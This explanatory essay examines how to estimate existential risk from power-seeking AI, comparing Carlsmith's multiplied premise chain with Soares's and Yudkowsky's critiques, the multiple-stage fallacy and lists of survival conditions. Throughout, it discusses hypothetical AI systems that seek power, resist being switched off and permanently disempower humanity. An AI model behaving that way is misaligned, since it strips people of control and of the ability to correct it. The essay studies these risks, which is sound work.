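# Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments for risk from power-seeking AI

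## The two ways of setting out the argument

Some researchers think that future AI systems may try to gain power that nobody meant them to have, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. Several people have tried to estimate this risk, commonly by breaking the argument for it into premises, giving each premise a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Such an argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that its conclusion follows only if all of its premises are true. In a *disjunctive* argument, the conclusion follows if any one of several conditions is true. Some people who think the risk is very high say that the case for worrying about AI is disjunctive, and that multiplying the probabilities therefore gives far too low an estimate.

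In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks 5% is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he put his own probabilities into a three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix and got 77%.

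Carlsmith's numbers for those same three premises also come to about 5%. His estimate and Soares's therefore differ by a factor of fifteen on the same premises, so the number of premises can't fully explain the gap. Soares took a gap of that size as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagree about AI itself. He also blamed the form of the argument, because he worries that splitting a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce answers that are much too low, whatever the claim is about.

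### Carlsmith's six premises

In plain words, Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (defined below).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
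4. Some deployed APS systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It counts as planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough for it to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but is not strategically aware, because it models only the game. Carlsmith deliberately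 sets a low threshold for capability, which makes premise 1 easier to meet and premise 5 harder. He includes systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he warns readers to remember this when they assign probabilities.

*Power-seeking* here means an AI system's efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith counts only efforts that come from a problem with the system's objectives, not from a mistake. He is not worried about a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price, since that program has just failed at the job its designers gave it. He concentrates on power-seeking because other kinds of malfunction are easier to stop. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as the power it already has allows, and it won't resist when people try to switch it off.

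An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. In this argument, the event is permanent disempowerment by AI, whether one system ends up in charge or many do. Premise 6 must be separate because someone could accept the first five premises and still think the AI systems would create a good future.

### Why expect AI systems to seek power at all?

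The usual reason given for expecting AI systems to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. Carlsmith's formulation is narrower. An APS system is not fully aligned if, on some possible inputs, its faulty objectives would make it do things its designers didn't intend. If some of this behaviour involves strategically aware planning toward those objectives, then "in general and by default" we should expect the system to also seek power in unintended ways on some possible inputs.

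Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim, not a conceptual one, so it could turn out false. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly to send all the electricity to town A when it should also supply town B, but never considers plans that involve gaining more power for itself. Such a system is logically possible, and training might even produce it, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. Carlsmith is still doubtful, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this.

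The claim covers misaligned planners in general, but it requires only that they seek power on *some* possible input, and Carlsmith says outright that not all such power-seeking is especially harmful. The claim has two versions. Under *strong convergence*, almost any capable, misaligned agent will seek power by default, and on a scale that threatens humanity. Under *weak convergence*, such agents are only somewhat more likely to seek power than they would otherwise be.

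Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strong version and that its defenders have not established it. Power could be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and an agent could pursue power without going so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Carlsmith had already responded to a version of this objection. He writes that most people will never try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent pursues depends on how easily it can get it, and very capable AI systems might get it easily.

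These two examples don't quite conflict, because picking up a cheque hurts nobody and Thorstad's point is about what agents will do to others. Settling the matter would require knowing whether a misaligned AI system would have anything like his scruples, and neither example is evidence about that. Thorstad also claims only that the leading arguments fall short, which isn't evidence that AI systems won't seek power.

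Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. His formal model counts a goal as convergent, roughly, if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. This is a much weaker condition than requiring that agents with almost any final goals would pursue it. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but limited use for it in prediction, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents people worry about most.

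### The rules of probability the dispute turns on

Suppose a cellar has two pumps, A and B, and each has a 10% chance of failing this winter.

The *conditional probability* $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that B fails given that A fails. It can be very different from 10%. If pumps tend to fail because a storm has cut off the electricity, then A's failure is evidence that B has failed too, and $P(B \mid A)$ might be 50%.

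The *chain rule* gives the probability that both fail:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

With the storm this is 10% × 50% = 5%. For a longer list one keeps multiplying, and each new factor assumes that everything earlier on the list has happened. Carlsmith states his premises in this conditional way, and this is what entitles him to multiply them. (Thorstad restates the same six as unconditional claims. That suits his purpose, but one couldn't safely multiply probabilities attached to that version.)

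For the probability that *at least one* pump fails, add the two probabilities and take away the overlap, which the sum has counted twice:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

With the storm: 10% + 10% − 5% = 15%.

Two special cases are easy to mix up. Events are *independent* if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so that $P(B \mid A) = P(B)$. They are *mutually exclusive* if they can't both happen. This is nearly the opposite of independence, because if one event happens, you know the other hasn't. Here are all three situations, with each pump still failing 10% of the time.

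| How the failures are related | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Shared cause (the storm) | 5% | 15% |
| Mutually exclusive | 0% | 20% |

When events share a cause, it is more likely that all of them happen, and less likely that at least one does, than if they were independent. Someone who wrongly treats them as independent will therefore underestimate the probability of the conjunction and overestimate that of the disjunction, whether the events are hopeful or alarming.

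*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, points out that a disaster that requires several conditions together can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and that a disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as probable as the most probable of them. These limits hold however the conditions are related.

### Turning the list round

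Saying that a cellar floods only if both its pumps fail is the same as saying that it stays dry if either pump works. In general, "catastrophe needs A and B" is equivalent to "survival needs not-A or not-B". Both forms also give the same probabilities. Suppose the first pump has a 90% chance of working, and the second has a 50% chance of working if the first fails. The chance of a dry cellar is then 90% + (10% × 50%) = 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of a flood. Multiplying the chances of failure, 10% × 50%, also gives 5%.

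Every conjunctive account of catastrophe is therefore also a disjunctive account of survival, and logic alone can't favour either wording. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and gets about 95% for avoiding the scenario. Soares called this "no consolation", and he was right that it doesn't meet his objection. The restated list contains the same premises and the same doubts about them, so any bias in the 5% estimate carries over to the 95%.

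Soares wanted a different list, on which *survival* requires several things all to go right. This means that any one of several failures is enough for catastrophe, which is a new claim about the world and does not follow from Carlsmith's premises.

Read strictly, both lists can be right, because each gives a lower bound on the risk, and two different lower bounds can both be true. If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, there is a catastrophe, but there might also be one if some premise is false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound, as he says. If survival requires everything on a list like Soares's, the chance that something on it fails is also a lower bound. The conflict arises because Carlsmith thinks his bound is close to the true risk, and a much higher bound would show that it isn't. In that case, either the survival list includes things that survival doesn't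 require, or someone has got some of the probabilities wrong.

It's easy to misjudge the probabilities of the steps in a way that depends on how the argument is set out. Someone who feels unsure about two independent steps and gives each 50% ends up with 25% if the conclusion needs both and 75% if either is enough, even though they are equally unsure about the steps in both cases.

Carlsmith's replies, printed alongside Soares's comments, accept that this danger exists but not that disjunctive lists are the general cure. He thinks each argument has a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation should show. For example, if someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive,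 but objected that Carlsmith had treated survival as disjunctive when it is conjunctive. They therefore disagree about which list describes the world accurately and which one people can assign sensible probabilities to.

### Two different claims called "disjunctive"

People who call AI risk disjunctive may mean that AI systems could come to disempower humanity in many ways, or that survival has many necessary conditions. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, uses the word in the second sense, arguing that a range of technical, organisational and global problems all need to go well. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the word to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AI systems capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It calls this claim disjunctive because any one of several advantages, such as speed,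 would be enough to make it true. This is a disjunctive reason to believe one step of the argument, and the later steps still need separate support.

A long list of ways for AI systems to take over does not by itself show that humanity needs many separate things to go right, because one good safeguard might block most of the list. If water can enter a cellar from the river, from a burst pipe or through the ground, but one pump can deal with all of it, there are three routes to a flood and only one survival condition, which is that the pump works. Another cellar might be at risk only from the river but need the pump to work, the electricity to stay on and somebody to be at home to flip the switch, which gives it one route and three survival conditions.

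The two claims also affect a premise chain like Carlsmith's differently. Ways of taking over, such as hacking or building new weapons, mostly belong inside premise 5, so adding more of them can only push that premise's probability toward 100%. If premises 1 to 4 had a joint probability of 20%, the chain's total could not exceed 20% however many ways were added. The overall risk could be higher only if disaster could also happen by routes on which an earlier premise is false. The wiki entry's example of a mixed model includes such a route, since the disaster happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds on its own.

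### What to ask of an estimate

Anyone judging an estimate of this kind has to answer these questions, preferably in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. How likely is each premise once one really supposes that the earlier ones are true, and how much of the risk lies outside the chain?
2. Does survival truly need everything on the list of survival conditions, and do one person's numbers for that list fit the same person's numbers for the chain?
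3. What are the routes to catastrophe, and does the list count any of them twice?
4. Which factors would make several routes, or several survival conditions, more or less likely together?
5. Given the answers so far, how strong must the tendency to seek power be? Would weak convergence do, if there are enough routes?
6. Does the total agree with forecasts that people have reached by other methods?

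## Estimating the risk by multiplying premises

In April 2021, Carlsmith gave his six premises these conditional probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that don't seek power is much harder than building tempting ones that do | 40% | 21% |
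| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has lost its power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is his personal forecast of AI progress. It draws on other research at Open Philanthropy, and he encourages readers to substitute their own estimate. Anyone who now treats premise 1 as certain and keeps his other estimates gets a total of about 8%. He puts premise 2 at 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want done. The other 20% mostly covers the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks well enough.

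He had the most trouble with premise 3. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever input it received, but the premise concerns only the inputs a system would meet in use. He thinks training against visible power-seeking and restricting what the system can do might be enough for those inputs, so he settled on 40%.

He put premise 4 at 65% because he expected less responsible developers to deploy risky systems anyway and put pressure on everyone else to follow. He weighed this against the smaller accidents that would probably have warned people by then, and everyone's strong motive to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the disempowerment of everyone. He thinks the world might still respond effectively at that point, though things would look dire, and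 he chose 40%. He says he hasn't thought much about premise 6, but he thinks it very likely that losing all power permanently and by accident would ruin humanity's prospects.

The product is about 5%, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. He later raised his estimate to more than 10% but didn't give new numbers for the premises. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% would bring the product above 10%, so the later estimate doesn't require a large change of mind.

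The three premises in the version from his appendix are that APS systems become possible and affordable to build (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look worth deploying (35%), and that the unsafe ones disempower humanity to a degree that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). These multiply to 4.6%. The second figure is 35% rather than 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer flawed systems would look worth deploying.

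### Silver's forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to at most 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

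Trump's winning the nomination doesn't by itself prove that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things do happen. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, pointed out that by late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's stages imply a chance of only 50% × 50% = 25% at that point. Even if 2% was sensible in August, the 25% looks like a mistake.

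Yudkowsky coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each too low a probability, and multiplying the probabilities into a tiny number. He traced the fallacy to three errors.

People fail to update on the earlier stages. Anyone estimating Trump's chances at stage five has to imagine that he has already won the first four, and therefore that much of what they believed about him in August was wrong. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he had seemed in August, trying to collect delegates in the spring. Silver certainly knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argued that even people who know it update much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

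Silver's later forecasts fit this. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces his list of them: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Even if Trump had passed two stages by January, another four at 50% each would have given him only 6%. As he watched the campaign, Silver had raised his forecast to about twice what his own stages allowed.

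People also treat optional stages as required. The sixth stage, the "Endgame", was supposed to be a fight at the party convention, but it never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. This error probably had little effect here, since dropping the stage only raises the forecast from 1.6% to 3.1%. Yudkowsky wrote in his original text, before the race was over, that the error didn't seem to have played a critical role.

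People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If their estimates drift toward the middle at every stage, a longer list of stages produces a smaller product whatever the claim is, and a motivated sceptic can always think of more stages. Yudkowsky thought people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid high probabilities, because 90% looks immodest to them. Yet the market price in March required a probability of about 80% that Trump would get enough delegates and about 90% that he would then get through the convention.

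Yudkowsky advised giving up the method entirely, calling it "a doomed methodology". Silver thought instead that most of the problem may have been that he had no statistical model behind his early forecasts. In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he says that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages with a probability of about 71% each give 12.5%, the middle of that range, so by Silver's own reckoning a fairly modest error at each stage made the 2% total about six times too small.

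### Soares's arithmetic

Soares applied the same criticism to Carlsmith. If someone breaks a claim into $n$ steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each one, their answer will tend toward

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = \frac{1}{2^n}$$

That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, regardless of the subject. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. He worried that the report's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

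The coincidence is weak evidence, because a range from 1.6% to 12.5% includes most of the answers a moderately worried person might give, whatever their reasons. If a pull toward 50% were producing the numbers, the three-premise estimate should also have been about eight times higher than the six-premise one, but Carlsmith got roughly 5% from both. That match doesn't rule out such a pull, because he didn't estimate the two versions separately. He says he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent throughout.

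Soares got his 77% on the short version by multiplying 85%, 95% and 95%, and most of his remaining hope was that AI would take longer to arrive than he expected. He then guessed that he would reach a lower number with the six-premise version, and tried it. His estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He inferred that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either, and that his real probability was higher than he had calculated.

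He seems to be right about that. A longer list can reasonably give a lower total if it requires more, but his longer list didn't require more. He was certain of premise 2 given premise 1, so adding it should have changed nothing, but his figure for the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems that pursue what their designers intend) fell from 95% to 90%. The last premise of the short version amounts to premises 4, 5 and 6 together. He gave it 95%, but gave the three separately 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 90%. Some of this may be rounding, since he chose numbers in steps of five points and would have needed about 97.5% for both premises 4 and 5 to keep their product at 95%.

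The length of the list therefore lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points. The estimate of someone less alert to the problem might fall further. But Soares still got 69% from the six premises that gave Carlsmith 5%, so most of the gap must come from what they expect of AI systems and governments.

More than half of their disagreement, measured as a ratio, is about the last premise of the short version, to which Soares assigns 95% and Carlsmith 20%. Soares expects few AI systems to be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, because he thinks abilities will jump past that range. He also doesn't expect people to learn much from a near miss. He says Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he bet that the world wouldn't even stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

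Carlsmith found the pandemic example "fairly compelling", but he thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to provoke that response, but predicted that it won't happen, because so few systems would be dangerous enough to do that much harm and no more.

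Carlsmith conceded one point. He had been thinking about revising premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment may be more closely correlated than he had assumed. This revision would address Yudkowsky's complaint about updating. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would double Carlsmith's overall risk estimate.

### Why the positive version is no answer

Carlsmith's positive version, which lists ways to avoid the catastrophe, only replaces each probability with 100% minus itself. In the short form, 65%, 35% and 20% become 35%, 65% and 80%. The original three multiply to about 5%, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe had to come out at about 95%.

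He meant this version to guard against a different bias. Some people think scepticism is a virtue, and give a low probability to any claim they are shown. Someone who gives 40% to every claim, however it is worded, would get 40% × 40% × 40%, or about a 6% chance of catastrophe, from the negative list. On the positive list, they would give each means of escape 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of missing each one and a 60% × 60% × 60%, or about 22%, chance of catastrophe. The difference between the two answers reveals the bias.

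Rewording the premises doesn't reveal a bias toward 50%. Someone who gives every claim 50% will give its negation 50% too, so they get 12.5% both times. Soares made the general point that a list of $n$ ways to survive pushes the estimated chance of survival toward $1 - 1/2^n$, which is 87.5% for three ways and 98% for six. He wanted a list of things that survival *requires* instead, and there the same bias pushes the estimate down.

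### The case for multiplying

Multiplying is valid in itself, because the chain rule is a theorem. The errors Yudkowsky describes are in what people put into the formula and in how they read the result, which they take as the probability of the conclusion when it is only the probability of one way it could come true. He thinks people make these errors so consistently that the formula is useless to them, but there is little evidence for this claim about people's track record.

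Kaufman (2016) made this complaint in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (preserving a dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival) would work for him, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Nobody knows yet whether cryonics will work, so Silver's forecast is the only one of the two examples with a known outcome, and it became famous because it failed.

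Kaufman also rejected the specific criticisms. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post stated, so he had estimated the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business given that society hadn't collapsed. He thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a civilisation able to scan his brain would probably have very cheap computers. He had considered other routes to revival and given the main one, physical repair of the body, a less than 0.1% chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded a threshold he set before calculating it.

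He conceded that it's hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has seen the earlier steps happen, and he called this a reason to take such estimates much less seriously. He also conceded that his first attempt had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons, and he corrected this.

Kaufman supported the general method with the example of businesses that predict what share of people will become customers by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can usually measure its steps on people who have already gone through them, and nobody has measured how often a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems leads to the disempowerment of humanity. The example is good evidence that multiplying works when the inputs can be measured,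 but it gives little evidence that people can guess them.

A more recent exchange shows that calling one's probabilities conditional settles little. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated the risk in five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training then fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He anticipated the objection that this was a multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages.

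Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so doesn't clear him. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his numbers partly by taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by how such things usually go and setting its details aside. Harms thinks this makes no sense when a step depends on a long chain of specific suppositions. Suppose someone estimates the chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time for a century. They know nothing in particular about 2093, so they give it a cautious-sounding 99%. If they do the same for every year, they end up with a 63% chance of extinction. Taking the outside view on each step produces a very high estimate of the risk here, so it doesn't always favour the optimist.

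The two 30% figures are suspect in the same way. If ordinary training has failed to align these systems, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and he should be less confident in the better methods too. Yet he gives both ordinary training and the better methods a 70% chance of success. He could defend this if he thought the better methods would otherwise have had, say, a 90% chance, but he would need to argue for that.

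Carlsmith may also have counted the same doubt several times. He writes that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and that he tried to work this doubt "hazily" into his probabilities. The doubt is reasonable, but if the first three premises had come true, one should trust the rest more, as Soares argues. If Carlsmith lowered the probability of every premise for the same doubt, he counted it up to six times. He doesn't say how he divided it among the premises. He also worried about a bias toward overestimating the risk, since most of the people he discusses these issues with are selected for being concerned about them.

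Carlsmith's main defence is that each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", which he argues doesn't change when the argument is written with fewer premises. Fewer premises may only hide how much a claim requires, and people then overrate it because they never look at its parts. He thinks the argument for AI risk has at least two separate requirements: advanced AI must arrive, and everyone must lose power as a result. He puts the minimum at about three premises. Reasonable people can be unsure whether AI will arrive by 2070 and separately unsure whether alignment is hard, and he doesn't see how listing these as two premises stretches the argument artificially.

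He also suggests that when the stages of an argument share a cause, the forecaster make that cause a premise. If Trump's chances at every stage depended mostly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate how likely that is, then add the chance that he wins without it. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for a shared cause include a very fast jump in capabilities and a generally incompetent response from the world. He expects a weaker link between when AI arrives and how hard alignment is, except that both bear on whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

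This remedy is better than Yudkowsky's refusal to multiply at all, because giving one number for the whole claim doesn't remove anyone's biases and makes them harder to see. But the remedy depends on judgement at the point where Soares thinks Carlsmith's judgement failed, and premises can feel natural to someone even when they don't reflect the argument's true structure.

### Checks for any premise chain

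A reader can catch a good deal by trying a few things on the numbers.

One way to check a chain of premises is to suppose that all but the last few have just come true, and see whether the remaining probabilities still seem right. Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance of catastrophe once premises 1 to 4 are true. In that scenario, AI systems that nobody can easily make safe have sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. If 38% then seems far too low, the later premises need higher probabilities. A chain fails this check when its later probabilities don't take the earlier premises into account. Silver's 25%, where the markets had 75%, is an example of this mistake seen in hindsight.

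The next step is to merge two or three neighbouring premises and estimate the merged claim afresh, before calculating the product. If the merged claim says the same thing as the separate premises, its probability should match the product of theirs, and Soares's estimates didn't match. If it requires less, it can't be less probable. Carlsmith's short version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so its probability should be no lower than the long version's. It comes out at 4.6%, against 5.1% for the long version, but this inconsistency is too small to matter in an estimate this rough.

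Splitting a premise into parts is also a useful check. If a premise with a probability of 90% is split into four parts, the parts need to average a little over 97% for their product to stay at 90%. Someone who gives each part 90% will end up with about 66%, despite having learned nothing new about the subject. If someone's total keeps falling as the list of premises gets longer, they are probably just uncomfortable with assigning high probabilities.

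A reader can test the estimate by removing each premise in turn and asking whether the conclusion could still come true. If it easily could, as Trump could win without a convention fight, the product is only a lower bound and may be a poor one. Carlsmith's premises 4 to 6 pass this test, because practically any story in which AI systems take over includes them. It is less clear that the conclusion requires premises 2 and 3, since a developer might build dangerous systems out of curiosity or deploy one by accident.

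Another warning sign is that the probabilities cluster around the middle. Four of Carlsmith's six lie between 40% and 65%. This proves nothing by itself, because some questions really are close to even, and he gives considerations on both sides of each. One way to test each number is to ask what evidence would move it to 95% or to 5%. If nothing comes to mind, the number probably reflects a general unease about predicting the future, and the same unease may have influenced all the others.

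Short chains need the opposite check. The last premise of Carlsmith's three-premise version requires that people deploy unsafe systems, that those systems seek power, that nobody stops them in time, that humanity's loss of power is permanent, and that the future is much worse as a result. Someone who gives that premise 95% should be able to identify which of these five conditions they doubt most and still give that condition at least 95%.

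## Estimating the risk by listing what survival requires

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suggests countering the bias he sees in chains of premises by writing a second conjunctive argument, for survival, and making the two agree. If their estimates are far apart, the form of the argument has strongly influenced at least one of them.

Soares gives an example. Suppose that to reach 2070 alive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that is competent and alert to the problem. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

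$$0.50 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.225$$

These numbers give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% risk. Soares says they aren't his numbers and that he only wants to show what such an argument feels like, though the risk they give is almost exactly his own estimate of 77%. Anyone who finds these numbers reasonable and has also multiplied Carlsmith's premises to get 5% holds two estimates that can't both be right, and has to work out which of their numbers they don't really believe.

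Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that the answer depends mainly on whether survival requires all three things, and that nobody should be certain it does. Humanity might survive even if advanced AI arrives within 20 years, and a mediocre research field might solve an easy version of the problem. He was also unsure what a probability that "you need all three" would mean, because it seemed to be a probability about his own probabilities.

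One can get round that puzzle by asking how likely survival is when something on the list is missing:

$$P(\text{survive}) = P(\text{all}) \times P(\text{survive} \mid \text{all}) + P(\text{not all}) \times P(\text{survive} \mid \text{not all})$$

Soares's example assumes that humanity is safe if all three conditions hold and has no chance of surviving otherwise. If humanity instead has a 30% chance without the full set, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%. To reach the 95% that Carlsmith's chain implies, the chance of surviving without the full set has to be about 94%. So a person can accept both the 22.5% chance that all three conditions hold and the 5% risk only if they think humanity would nearly always survive with too little time, a hard problem or an incompetent field. Few people would say that without some further reason, and they should be arguing about that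 reason.

The example's deadline creates another flaw. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be possible and affordable by 2070, in which case they can't disempower anyone by then, whatever the research culture is like. On his figures, the chance of avoiding this catastrophe is therefore at least 35%, which is already more than 22.5%. Soares gives an 85% chance that APS systems will arrive, so even on his figures the chance of avoiding it is at least 15%. The list should have started by assuming that the systems arrive, because its conditions matter only if they do.

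A reviewer of Carlsmith's report made a similar complaint by comparing the problem to board games, where good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they would feel confident of winning. The reviewer thinks people should likewise estimate the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, because asking only whether catastrophe will be avoided makes the risk look too small. Carlsmith's premises lead a reader to picture a single AI system or group of systems and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Asking about a safe state makes the reader consider everyone who might build such a system, including latecomers.

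The risk can depend heavily on the number of developers. Suppose ten organisations could build a dangerous system, and each has a 95% chance of never deploying one. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them does is only about 60%.

Carlsmith thought that estimating the chance of a full win was too broad, because it would bring in misuse of well-behaved AI, unrelated disasters and merely mediocre futures. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody will deploy systems that disempower it, and that his report could perhaps have stressed this more.

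### Soares's list of 2022

Soares later wrote a much longer list of conditions for survival, for people who thought he was predicting an unlikely disaster and couldn't see why he was so confident. He thinks most of the possible outcomes are ruin. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%, not counting misuse. His conditions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, and he sorts them into three groups.

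Some of the requirements concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI, no more capable than people can realistically align, to stop the world from being destroyed. A leading organisation must know of this strategy and accept it. The organisation then needs enough time to build an AGI, align it and use it, which very likely means that either nobody else can build one for several years or all its rivals are cautious and friendly. Governments must not blunder in ways that prevent any of this.

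Another group of requirements is technical. People working on alignment must be working productively and have a central influence on how AGI is built. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They need a lot of time unless their results can build on one another without a long sequence of steps. If the world can't hold off deploying a misaligned AGI while they finish, they must also do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.

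The remaining conditions concern the organisation that develops advanced AI. The team has to care about alignment in the right ways. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure and while experts disagree. Somebody has to notice the warning signs and have enough standing to be heard. The team must not split up in a way that spreads the technology, or leak the technology or the insights behind it, because losing its lead might leave it six months to work on alignment instead of three years.

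This comes to about fifteen conditions, and Soares says there are more. He doesn't give them probabilities, so his 90% isn't the result of a calculation. If there were fifteen independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 21%. At 80% each, it would be 3.5%. Soares doesn't endorse multiplying them, because he thinks most of them depend on how competent humanity is in general.

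He makes two concessions that matter more than he seems to allow. First, some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make good teamwork or worldwide coordination unnecessary. Second, humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for example by making detailed computer emulations of human brains before anyone builds an AGI. He says this kind of escape sets a minimum chance of survival, though he thinks that minimum is low.

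But survival doesn't require a condition if something else can replace it. Most of the list describes the requirements of one plan, in which a careful organisation builds an aligned AGI first and uses it to end the danger from AGIs built by others. Under a lasting worldwide ban on AGI, survival wouldn't require managers who can recognise a fake alignment solution. Such a list supports a risk above 90% only when combined with a separate argument that the other plans are hopeless.

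A commenter called titotal also pointed out that Soares's post assumes an early AGI that turned against humanity would win, but doesn't list this as a premise. Even if something on the list were certain to go wrong, the risk would only be as high as the chance that the resulting AI systems defeat humanity. A total above 90% therefore requires that chance to be above 90% too, and titotal thought it was quite low. He added that AI systems might do things nobody wants without causing extinction, so the alignment problem could be real without posing an existential risk.

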